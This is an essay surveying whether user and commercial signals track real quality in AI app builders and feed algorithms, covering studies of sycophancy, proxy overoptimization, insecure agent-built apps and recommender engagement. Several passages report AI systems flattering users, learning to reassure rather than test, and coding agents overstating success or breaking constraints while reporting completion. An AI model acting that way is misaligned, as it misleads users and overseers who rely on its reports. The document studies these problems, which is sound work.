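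A coding agent would have similar hints. Someone who asks for a database transaction can probably check the code, but someone who asks for "a page where customers can book" probably can't. An agent could learn to test its work for the first user and merely reassure the second. If few users were like the second, average quality would hardly change. This is conjecture, but it gives a company a reason to examine quality scores separately for people who don't read code.

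The experiment has serious limits. Language models played the users, following the researchers' instructions, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in one of their four settings unrealistic. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on longer ones was unstable. The researchers respond that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for training to produce harmful behavior, and point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human ratings led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

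By contrast, the Qwen Team later found that training on engineers' reactions helped its model pass more tests. Two differences from the simulation probably explain much of this. First, the engineers could run the code, so they would often have complained about a false report of success. Second, the team trained on old conversations, so its model couldn't try new behavior and learn what pleased people, whereas the chatbot in the simulation did so in every round. Cursor trains its model repeatedly, as in the simulation, but its users can see many of the failures. An app builder that trained continuously on whether users published their apps would also be training repeatedly, but with users who can't see those failures.

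### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

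The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

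A primary reward that discourages flattery can stop doing so as user ratings gain weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.3 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, flattery loses 0.14 on the primary part and gains 0.09 on ratings, so training discourages it. At 50%, it loses 0.10 and gains 0.15, so training encourages it. If a company raised the weight in small steps, the net penalty for flattery would shrink until the weight reached 40%, and beyond that training would favor flattery.

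OpenAI's evidence doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It describes its explanation as an early assessment.

The account of the release decision is more damaging to the idea that user signals correct themselves. Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the positive results. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

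Users' reactions helped expose the problem within days, as Cursor's argument predicts, but the reactions OpenAI had measured beforehand favored the launch. One difference from Marta's case is that users can read sycophantic answers, compare them, and recognize a pattern. Marta's customers can't find a missing lock in her booking form by talking to one another, at least until two of them are double-booked for the same evening.

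In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It then promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgment. Longer-term signals, which seem like another remedy, have their own problems.

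### Selecting replies for retention

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), Chai Research reported one of the earliest public attempts to optimize a language model for retention. The company runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, a smaller model scored them, and the user received the one with the highest score. This method left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

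Irvine and colleagues trained three versions of the scoring model on logged conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without requesting a new one, and the third predicted both. They tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group that received replies without any selection.

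| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not request a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Even two measures of engagement can rank the same changes differently. Of the three models, the one that lengthened conversations the most retained the fewest users, so a company that tracked only conversation length would have picked it.

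Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal and measured nothing else, so the study can't show whether people were better off. Someone who returns after a month may enjoy the conversations or may be lonely and unable to stop. The study does show that selection alone can substantially increase retention, which rose by almost a third even though the chatbot learned nothing from these users.

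Later practice went further. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated account by engineers of conversational models, describes scoring models that predict whether a user will return the next day or the next week. The engineers use these predictions as rewards to train the chatbot's weights between releases. They call retention-based rewards still experimental and rely on online A/B tests of engagement and retention for the final evaluation. Because these tests also measure retention, they can show that a scoring model predicted it badly but not that it was the wrong goal.

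### Is choosing safer than training?

App builders mostly use commercial signals to choose between options rather than to train models. Research on overoptimization, or pushing a proxy so far that the true goal suffers, suggests that choosing is safer mainly because it usually stops optimizing the proxy earlier.

Gao and colleagues needed a true goal that they could measure cheaply, so they used a large scoring model in place of people. They trained smaller scoring models on its judgments to serve as proxies, then optimized a language model against them. They did this either by changing the language model's weights with reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, as Chai did with n = 4. With both methods, the score from the large model first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

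They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. For best-of-n selection it equals

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With the natural logarithm, choosing the better of two gives 0.19, the best of four 0.64 and the best of ten 1.40. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

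R = d(α − βd) for selection and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly it turns into harm. Both numbers depend on the quality of the proxy. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration for selection. The true score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from two or ten candidates stays well short of the peak.

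However, a company that selects hard enough on a proxy can do as much damage as one that trains on it. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same increase in the proxy score, selection and reinforcement learning led to true scores that looked similar, although reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first and reached a higher peak.

Repeated A/B tests can add up to strong selection, pushing a product a long way toward its signal even when each choice is small and sensible. Suppose a company runs 100 tests on independent features and keeps the better of two versions each time. The KL divergences add up to about 19, whereas Gao and colleagues reached only 10 when they selected from 60,000 answers. The comparison is rough because real tests are noisy, many changes make no difference, and Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods.

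Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowered true performance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimization in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate scoring model. Training without a scoring model, as the Qwen Team did, therefore doesn't rule out overoptimization.

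More data raises the safe limit only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in their model the true gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With little optimization, K is the smaller term, so more data would not help. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the second term by only about 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

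These studies probably understate the problem with commercial signals. In both experiments that used a stand-in for people, the same scoring model produced the comparisons and defined the true goal. The proxy was wrong only because it had learned imperfectly, so more data brought it closer to the goal. More data would not fix a publish rate in the same way, because it measures publishing rather than user welfare. Even with unlimited data, the company in the example of a hundred builds would still choose persuasion over repairs, because persuasion leads to 50 published apps and repairs lead to 46.5.

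It could also make that mistake in a single A/B test, if one version happened to contain the repairs and the other the more convincing previews. Choosing between two versions limits how far the company can search for persuasive tricks, but doesn't stop it from picking a version that already contains one.

Selection does let engineers inspect the changes they are choosing between. When they have written both versions, they can list the differences and ask whether any of them could have raised the publish rate without improving the apps. A more finished preview or a missing warning would stand out. A training update adjusts billions of weights and provides no such list, so the company has to work out from the agent's behavior what it has learned.

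## Whether users can tell that an app does not work

Whether users notice a defect before they publish or pay depends partly on how long it takes to show. Supporters of commercial signals assume that users notice most defects in time, and critics assume that users miss most of them, but neither assumption holds for every kind of defect.

| When the defect shows | Example on Marta's page | First signal it could affect |
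|---|---|---|
| At once | The calendar shows the wrong week | Her next message |
| On second use | New prices vanish when she reloads the page | A later complaint, or the publish rate |
| With many users | Two customers book the last kennel | Retention |
| After an attack | A stranger copies the customers' addresses | Retention, if she finds out |
| Never to the person who built the app | The form fails on older phones, and those customers call another kennel | None, except through fewer bookings |

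The double booking could take a very long time to appear. Suppose 30 customers a month book at random times. They form 435 pairs, and each pair has about a one in 1.3 million chance of booking within a second of each other, so two bookings would come that close about once in 250 years. With 3,000 customers a month it would happen three or four times a month, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of customers.

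But bookings come in clusters. If Marta emails everyone that August is open and 30 people book within ten minutes, one or two pairs will, on average, book within a second of each other. Two customers are also most likely to want the last free kennel during a rush like this. The fault could therefore stay hidden for years and then appear on her busiest day, long after the company had recorded that she published and paid.

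### Features that only look finished

Some features would fail as soon as anyone tried them, but nobody tries them. In *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, Replit engineers Zhong, Zhao and Carelli call these features, which look functional but aren't, "Potemkin interfaces". On Marta's page, one might be a button that is meant to email all her customers but only turns green when she clicks it.

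Replit responded by having the agent test its own work. The agent writes code that controls a browser through Playwright, a browser automation tool. It runs this code in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), which executes one piece of code, returns the result and waits for the next. Unlike the Qwen Team's planner, the agent can look at the page after each step before choosing what to try next.

According to Replit's *App Testing*, the agent moves a cursor around the app, enters mock data, reports what it found and fixes the problems. Replit released the feature in September 2025 with Agent 3, which it said could work on its own for up to 200 minutes (Replit, 2025). In a run that long, the agent may build dozens of features before the user tries the first, so it needs a way other than user feedback to find out that a button does not work.

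This kind of testing suits the faults in the first two rows of the table. An agent could find the broken email button by clicking it and checking whether a message was sent, and the missing prices by reloading the page. But an agent with one cursor can't make two bookings for the last kennel at once, and an agent signed in as Marta would see her customers' addresses whether or not strangers could see them too. To find those faults, the agent would have to think of opening a second browser or signing out.

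User reports are mixed and anecdotal. In the Replit forum thread *Unit Testing and User Acceptance Testing*, one user says the agent seems to do some testing but that errors still turn up often. That user had been repeatedly filling in the same forms by hand and had begun using another company's browser assistant instead. Another user, in *Automated Testing*, calls Replit's browser testing far too slow to use. Both were looking for faults, so they aren't typical of people who publish after a glance at the preview.

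### Open databases behind working pages

Marta's database holds her customers' names, home addresses and the dates when they will be away. A burglar could use that list, and she cannot tell from her screen whether one could read it.

Many Lovable apps keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The page in the visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can copy from the page's source. This is safe as long as the database has access rules, known as row-level security, that limit each visitor to the right rows. If the rules are missing or too broad, anyone with the key can read rows they shouldn't, possibly all of them, and the page looks no different to its owner.

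Users are also more likely to notice when one of these rules is too strict than when it is too loose. If a rule is too strict, Marta's booking list comes up empty, she complains, and the agent loosens the rule. If it is too loose, everything works for her and she has no reason to complain. A company that selected versions of its agent by how rarely users got stuck would therefore tend, other things equal, to favor versions that write looser rules. No one has published a test of this prediction.

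In early November 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt and Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, reported how often Lovable apps expose data. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. They examined the 34,545 that used Supabase and found that 24,664 of them sent database records to any visitor on the first page load, before any login.

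That step alone isn't a leak, since a shop's prices have to be public. The researchers then used the same key to make further read-only requests, without downloading whole databases, and found email addresses on 7,403 sites. The material also included more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, over 200,000 chat messages and 280,000 emails that one business had sent to its customers.

According to Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, the widely repeated figure of about 4,000 apps comes from a further step, in which the researchers used a classifier with a confidence threshold of 85% to pick out apps that exposed privacy-sensitive data. If the classifier's confidence was accurate, at most about 600 of the 4,000 should be false alarms.

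The 4,000 are about 12% of the 34,545 Supabase apps. The 2.5% given in headlines is too low because it is a share of all 159,041 projects, including 124,496 that didn't use Supabase and that the researchers never tested. Ganglani gives the share as 15.9% of the Supabase apps, but that would be about 5,500 apps. The 15.9% fits the 24,664 sites that sent records on load.

None of these rates applies to Lovable apps in general. Crissy Field warns that the archive is not a representative sample and that some of the email addresses are public contacts or test data. The firm also sells security reviews. On the other hand, the researchers left out Lovable's own database feature, so they could not count any apps that leak through it.

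Lovable called the exposure an industry-wide problem. Its documentation makes users responsible for ensuring that their apps are secure enough for their purpose. In 2025, a public vulnerability record had rated missing or weak access rules in Lovable-built sites 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Lovable disputed the record on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the app's data, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

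That is a hard responsibility for Marta to meet, since she would first have to know that access rules exist. Lovable gives her some help by automatically running a quick scan when she publishes, which checks for missing rules among other things. KIberblick says users can also start a deeper scan themselves. A warning from the quick scan would reveal a hidden fault before the app counts toward the publish rate. But a scan that only checks whether a rule exists can pass a rule that lets everybody in.

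### How common the flaws are

Other surveys have found the same fault outside Lovable, at different rates. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard, another security firm, found 16,326 Supabase databases that anyone could read, more than half of them containing personal data. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a vendor's page, adds that UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites by requesting a table named "users" from each. About 5% of the sites therefore had readable databases, and about 3% exposed personal data. Marta's customers would probably be in a table called "bookings", so this check might have missed them. The UpGuard researchers blame apps that coding agents built, but they sampled websites that use Supabase, regardless of how those sites were made.

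TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware ridden apps* mentions an earlier scan that found critical flaws in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, or about one in ten.

Sometimes the code is sound but the app is open to the public when it should be private. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them held sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* gives different figures for the same research, with more than 5,000 apps that had essentially no access control and close to 2,000 that seemed to expose private data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

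In November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported finding 35,578 apps made with Grok's Build mode that opened without a sign-in. Many were harmless, but *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data* (Popular AI, 2026) lists a hospital staff roster and an intensive care patient's clinical briefing among the rest. The apps' makers could have discovered the problem in seconds by opening the link in a browser where they weren't signed in, but presumably they never thought to try.

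*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most careful study of published apps. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source apps in which Claude Code, Lovable or a similar agent had started the project and written at least 90% of the code. Of the 8,695 web apps among them, 984 were online, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random.

Two agents each audited every app twice, with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Removing duplicates and flaws that the AI had not introduced left 2,125. Another agent then tried to trigger each one harmlessly in the live app, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 1,186, or about six per app. At least one flaw turned up in 91.0% of the apps, and the researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high in severity.

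People had put all 200 of these apps online, so publishing doesn't screen out security flaws. It could still favor safer apps slightly, which someone could test by auditing 200 of the 7,711 web apps that were never put online and comparing the rates. The study didn't compare these apps with apps written by people, so the 91.0% doesn't show that agents are worse than human programmers. Open-source projects with documentation are also probably not typical of what Marta and her fellow users build.

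Ordinary users would not find such flaws by clicking around. The audits used 2.85 billion tokens and 128 hours of computing time, or about 38 minutes per app, before any human review.

Views and upvotes can also fail to filter out apps that don't work. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of which he called critical, in a Lovable-hosted app that exposed the data of more than 18,000 users. Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had over 100,000 views and 400 upvotes, according to nottorp in *Security Researcher Finds 16 Vulnerabilities in Lovable-Hosted App Exposing 18,000 Users' Data*. This is a single case, but ranking apps by views or upvotes would have placed this one high.

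Attacks expose some of these faults, occasionally very fast. Moltbook, a social network built by prompting an agent, was breached within three days of its launch in January 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* attributes the breach to a Supabase database without row-level security and puts the loss at 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. But Moltbook was famous, and a thief who copied the list from a small kennel would have good reason to keep quiet. The people harmed would be the dog owners, who don't pay the app builder and so have no subscription to cancel.

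### What the agent reports about its own work

Someone who can't inspect an app has to rely largely on the agent's account of it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such accounts, from the SWE-chat sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, against records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 accounts (37.24%) contained at least one claim that contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. The standard was fairly lenient, because not running a test did not by itself count as unfaithful.

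The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In one session, the user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added some code and said the tables would now exist, but the same errors appeared after a restart. The agent found the cause only after the user objected. Its routine threw away every database command because each one began with a comment.

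The user caught this because the program visibly failed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, by Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), looks at failures that are harder to notice. They gave an agent 20 tasks in the business software of a fictional company, such as filling two orders for chairs within a budget and a deadline. They ran it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now well behind the best models. On ten easy tasks, the agent with Claude reliably scored above 80%. As the number of constraints grew, it began to break them, yet it "almost always reported success".

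In one task, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent picked vendors with words like "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names and never looked at their addresses, and the code ran without an error. Ivanov and colleagues think the overconfidence arises because the software rejects a malformed command immediately but accepts an order that violates policy. They give no rate for false reports, so their finding is an observation about a small set of tasks, not a measurement like the 37.24%.

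AI companies now track the problem themselves. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its Claude 5 system cards (the safety documents published with new models), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

An app builder could check reports before users read them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the agent's records. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The check doesn't depend on what the user notices. It would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have tested Marta's form with two simultaneous customers, but not one that truthfully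 reported building the form and never mentioned simultaneous customers.

### How well people judge programs and their own speed

People who read the code can also be misled. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer from a language model was correct. Some of the answers were programs. After the model had standard training on human feedback, people judged its answers correct more often, but it solved no more of the tasks. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that people wrote for them.

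The models are old now, and the time limit matters because a developer who works with a program for a month has many more chances to find its faults. Marta has a month, but she can't read the code, so she would find only the faults that the kennel's customers happened to run into.

People also misjudge things they experience directly. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

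The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up METR described in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so it probably understates the benefit.

The developers' mistaken belief about their speed matters more here than the speed itself. They were professionals judging their own working time, and they were wrong about whether they had sped up or slowed down. Their error also weakens Ziegler and colleagues' case for acceptance rate, which rested on how productive developers felt. METR's trial compared believed time with measured time, so it doesn't show that developers overlook bugs.

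### What users do catch

Users still catch many problems. In sessions where a user challenged a false or unsupported claim, Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of user messages, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Excluding the messages that raised the first challenge, the figure was still 30.71%. Resolving the problem took 4.3 further user turns on average and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. A company that reads its users' messages would easily detect problems of this kind.

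Those users were open-source developers, who could restart a server and read an error. Non-coders also complain when they can see the fault, as the Lovable user with the lagging website did, and users who get stuck leave more often. Signals like these carry information about correctness when a defect shows immediately. They should also reflect defects that appear on second use, as long as the user returns before the company records the signal.

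Until recently, most defects were probably visible. The best model in the original ViBench study built fewer than half of its apps correctly on the first try, so a signal that reflected only visible failures could still catch many defects. Agents have since become much better at what browser tests can check. If hidden defects decline more slowly, they will make up a growing share of those that remain, and the same publish rate will become weaker evidence of correct software, even though it is measured the same way. Deng and colleagues found that production-ready prompts and security-hardened agent software reduced vulnerabilities the most but did not eliminate them. A company has to decide to add these measures itself, since its users won't ask for them.

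Professional review catches some hidden faults before they cause problems, but many professionals don't check everything an agent writes, and Marta's page has no reviewer.

### From a hidden defect to a lost customer

No published study appears to link hidden defects in apps to what the apps' owners do later. Security researchers count flaws in published apps but don't know which owners kept paying. Lovable knows which users left, but its published figure concerns users who were visibly stuck. Yang and colleagues follow a false report only until the conversation ends.

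App-building platforms have the records to fill this gap in the evidence. Lovable already scans apps when users publish them, so it could check whether owners whose apps exposed data in January were as likely to still be paying in June as owners whose apps were protected. If they were, retention would not help detect this fault.

However, a raw comparison of retention between apps that expose private data and apps that don't could easily mislead. Only apps with real customers have private data to expose, and their owners are also the least likely to leave. Exposed apps might therefore show higher retention than the rest, and a company that took the correlation at face value would conclude that leaks don't harm its business. A fairer comparison would include only apps that store customer data and have similar traffic.

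The company would also need to separate owners who had been warned about a fault from those who hadn't. If Marta leaves after learning that strangers could read her customers' addresses, her departure shows that she cares about the leak, but it doesn't show that retention would have detected the leak if she hadn't known. The company couldn't ethically withhold warnings to create an unwarned group, but it could use data from the months before it began scanning for a given fault, when no one had received a warning.

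## What optimizing for engagement did in recommender systems

People also choose things they later regret, even when nothing about the choice is hidden. If that is common, helping users notice every defect would not be enough to make commercial signals track user welfare. Recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products that a website shows each user, have the longest record of optimizing for what people do. Companies have trained them for well over a decade on engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching.

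### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media feed, the software gathers posts it could show and predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post. It multiplies every probability by a weight for that action and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top. Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code in March 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists some of the weights. A like counted as much as half a repost, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. The table applies three of these weights to two invented posts.

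| Action | Weight | Chance for a friend's holiday photo | Chance for an insulting political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.195** | **0.835** |

The insult scores much higher, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Replies contribute 0.81 of its 0.835 points, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

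Twitter's formula also subtracted points for posts the user would probably mark as unwanted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that this feedback had a high weight. If the weight were −50, the two posts would tie if the user were about 1.3 percentage points more likely to reject the insult than the photo. But the penalty works only if people click "not interested" on posts they would rather not have seen.

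In 2026, X still ranked posts by a weighted combination of predicted user actions, according to *X algorithm*, the description in its code repository. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a later release, reports a weight of 0.004 for each second a user is expected to spend on a post, so 125 expected seconds add as much to the post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

### YouTube's three targets

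YouTube has repeatedly changed what its recommender optimizes for because each target rewarded something the company didn't want. At first the recommender relied heavily on clicks. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on one promising title after another, and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The recommender counted each click in the video's favor, even though the video wasn't what the fan was looking for.

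When YouTube added watch time as a ranking signal in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. Anyone judging the change by views alone would have reversed it, but retention rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people stay up late watching videos and wish they hadn't. So YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Few viewers respond, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given. YouTube holds back some real ratings to check the predictions. It now names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommendation system's two goals.

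Viewers' ratings still can't show whether a video is true. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it has human evaluators judge the quality of videos, and their judgments can override signals from viewers' behavior and ratings.

### When the user keeps going and wishes they had stopped

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform can harm its users while trying to help them. The platform in the paper's model cares only about users' welfare but can't observe it, so it maximizes the time they spend there. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would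 have been fine if it had held salad.

In the model, a user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing during that time.
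- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item whatever system 2 wants.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user wants to leave but can't until an item fails to tempt system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the two phases gives

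session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If welfare would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero. In an example with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the platform gradually picks more tempting items.

| Chance that an item tempts system 1 (p) | Average items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
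| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions nearly triple, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare.

The platform can't detect this in time from session length alone, because better content also lengthens sessions. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 without tempting system 1 would increase the number of items viewed to 20 and double welfare to 40. Raising p from 0 to about 0.91 instead would also increase the number of items viewed to 20, but welfare would fall to 10. An A/B test of session length would show the same result for both changes.

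In the model, a platform that maximized engagement would at first make its users better off if more tempting items were also somewhat more valuable. Suppose v rises from 3 toward 4 as p rises from 0 toward 1. Welfare then climbs from 20 to almost 25 at p = 0.68 before it starts to fall, and it reaches zero when sessions are about 40 items long.

The model shows what could happen, but not how often it does. It assumes the reflective self is right, though someone who planned to study all evening and watched comedy instead may have needed the break. It also assumes users correctly predict how a visit will turn out, so they never lose overall by opening the app. People who misjudge their own habits could end up worse off than if they had never signed up.

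### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose with users' stated preferences. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

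The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm also picked more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards.

Users preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a recent one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, users preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. A company that measured only behavior would therefore have been wrong about which political tweets its users said they wanted.

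The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good.

Ranking by stated preference had problems too. When the researchers reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by what that user wanted to see, anger and hostility declined. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. Users preferred the resulting feed, but it might reinforce what they already believed. Because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, they couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed civil posts from the other side.

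### Turning the algorithm off, and turning it on

Feelings reported right after reading a tweet may not last. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Over the next three months, users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But the researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes or on hostility toward the other party. A related experiment that changed how much users saw from sources on their own political side also found no effect on polarization.

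These results are evidence against the idea that the ranking algorithms were making each user steadily more hostile. They are weaker evidence that optimizing for engagement is harmless, because the feeds that the researchers switched off also optimized for content quality. Without those feeds, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Everyone outside the experiment also kept the algorithm, so people who post for a living still had reason to write posts that it would rank highly.

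A later experiment suggests another reason for the null results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on X users who were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, 4,965 of whom completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for those who had previously used the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect.

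Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss the effects of turning it on. The two groups also differed from the start, since users on the chronological feed had at some point opted out of the default and may react differently. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being or polarization.

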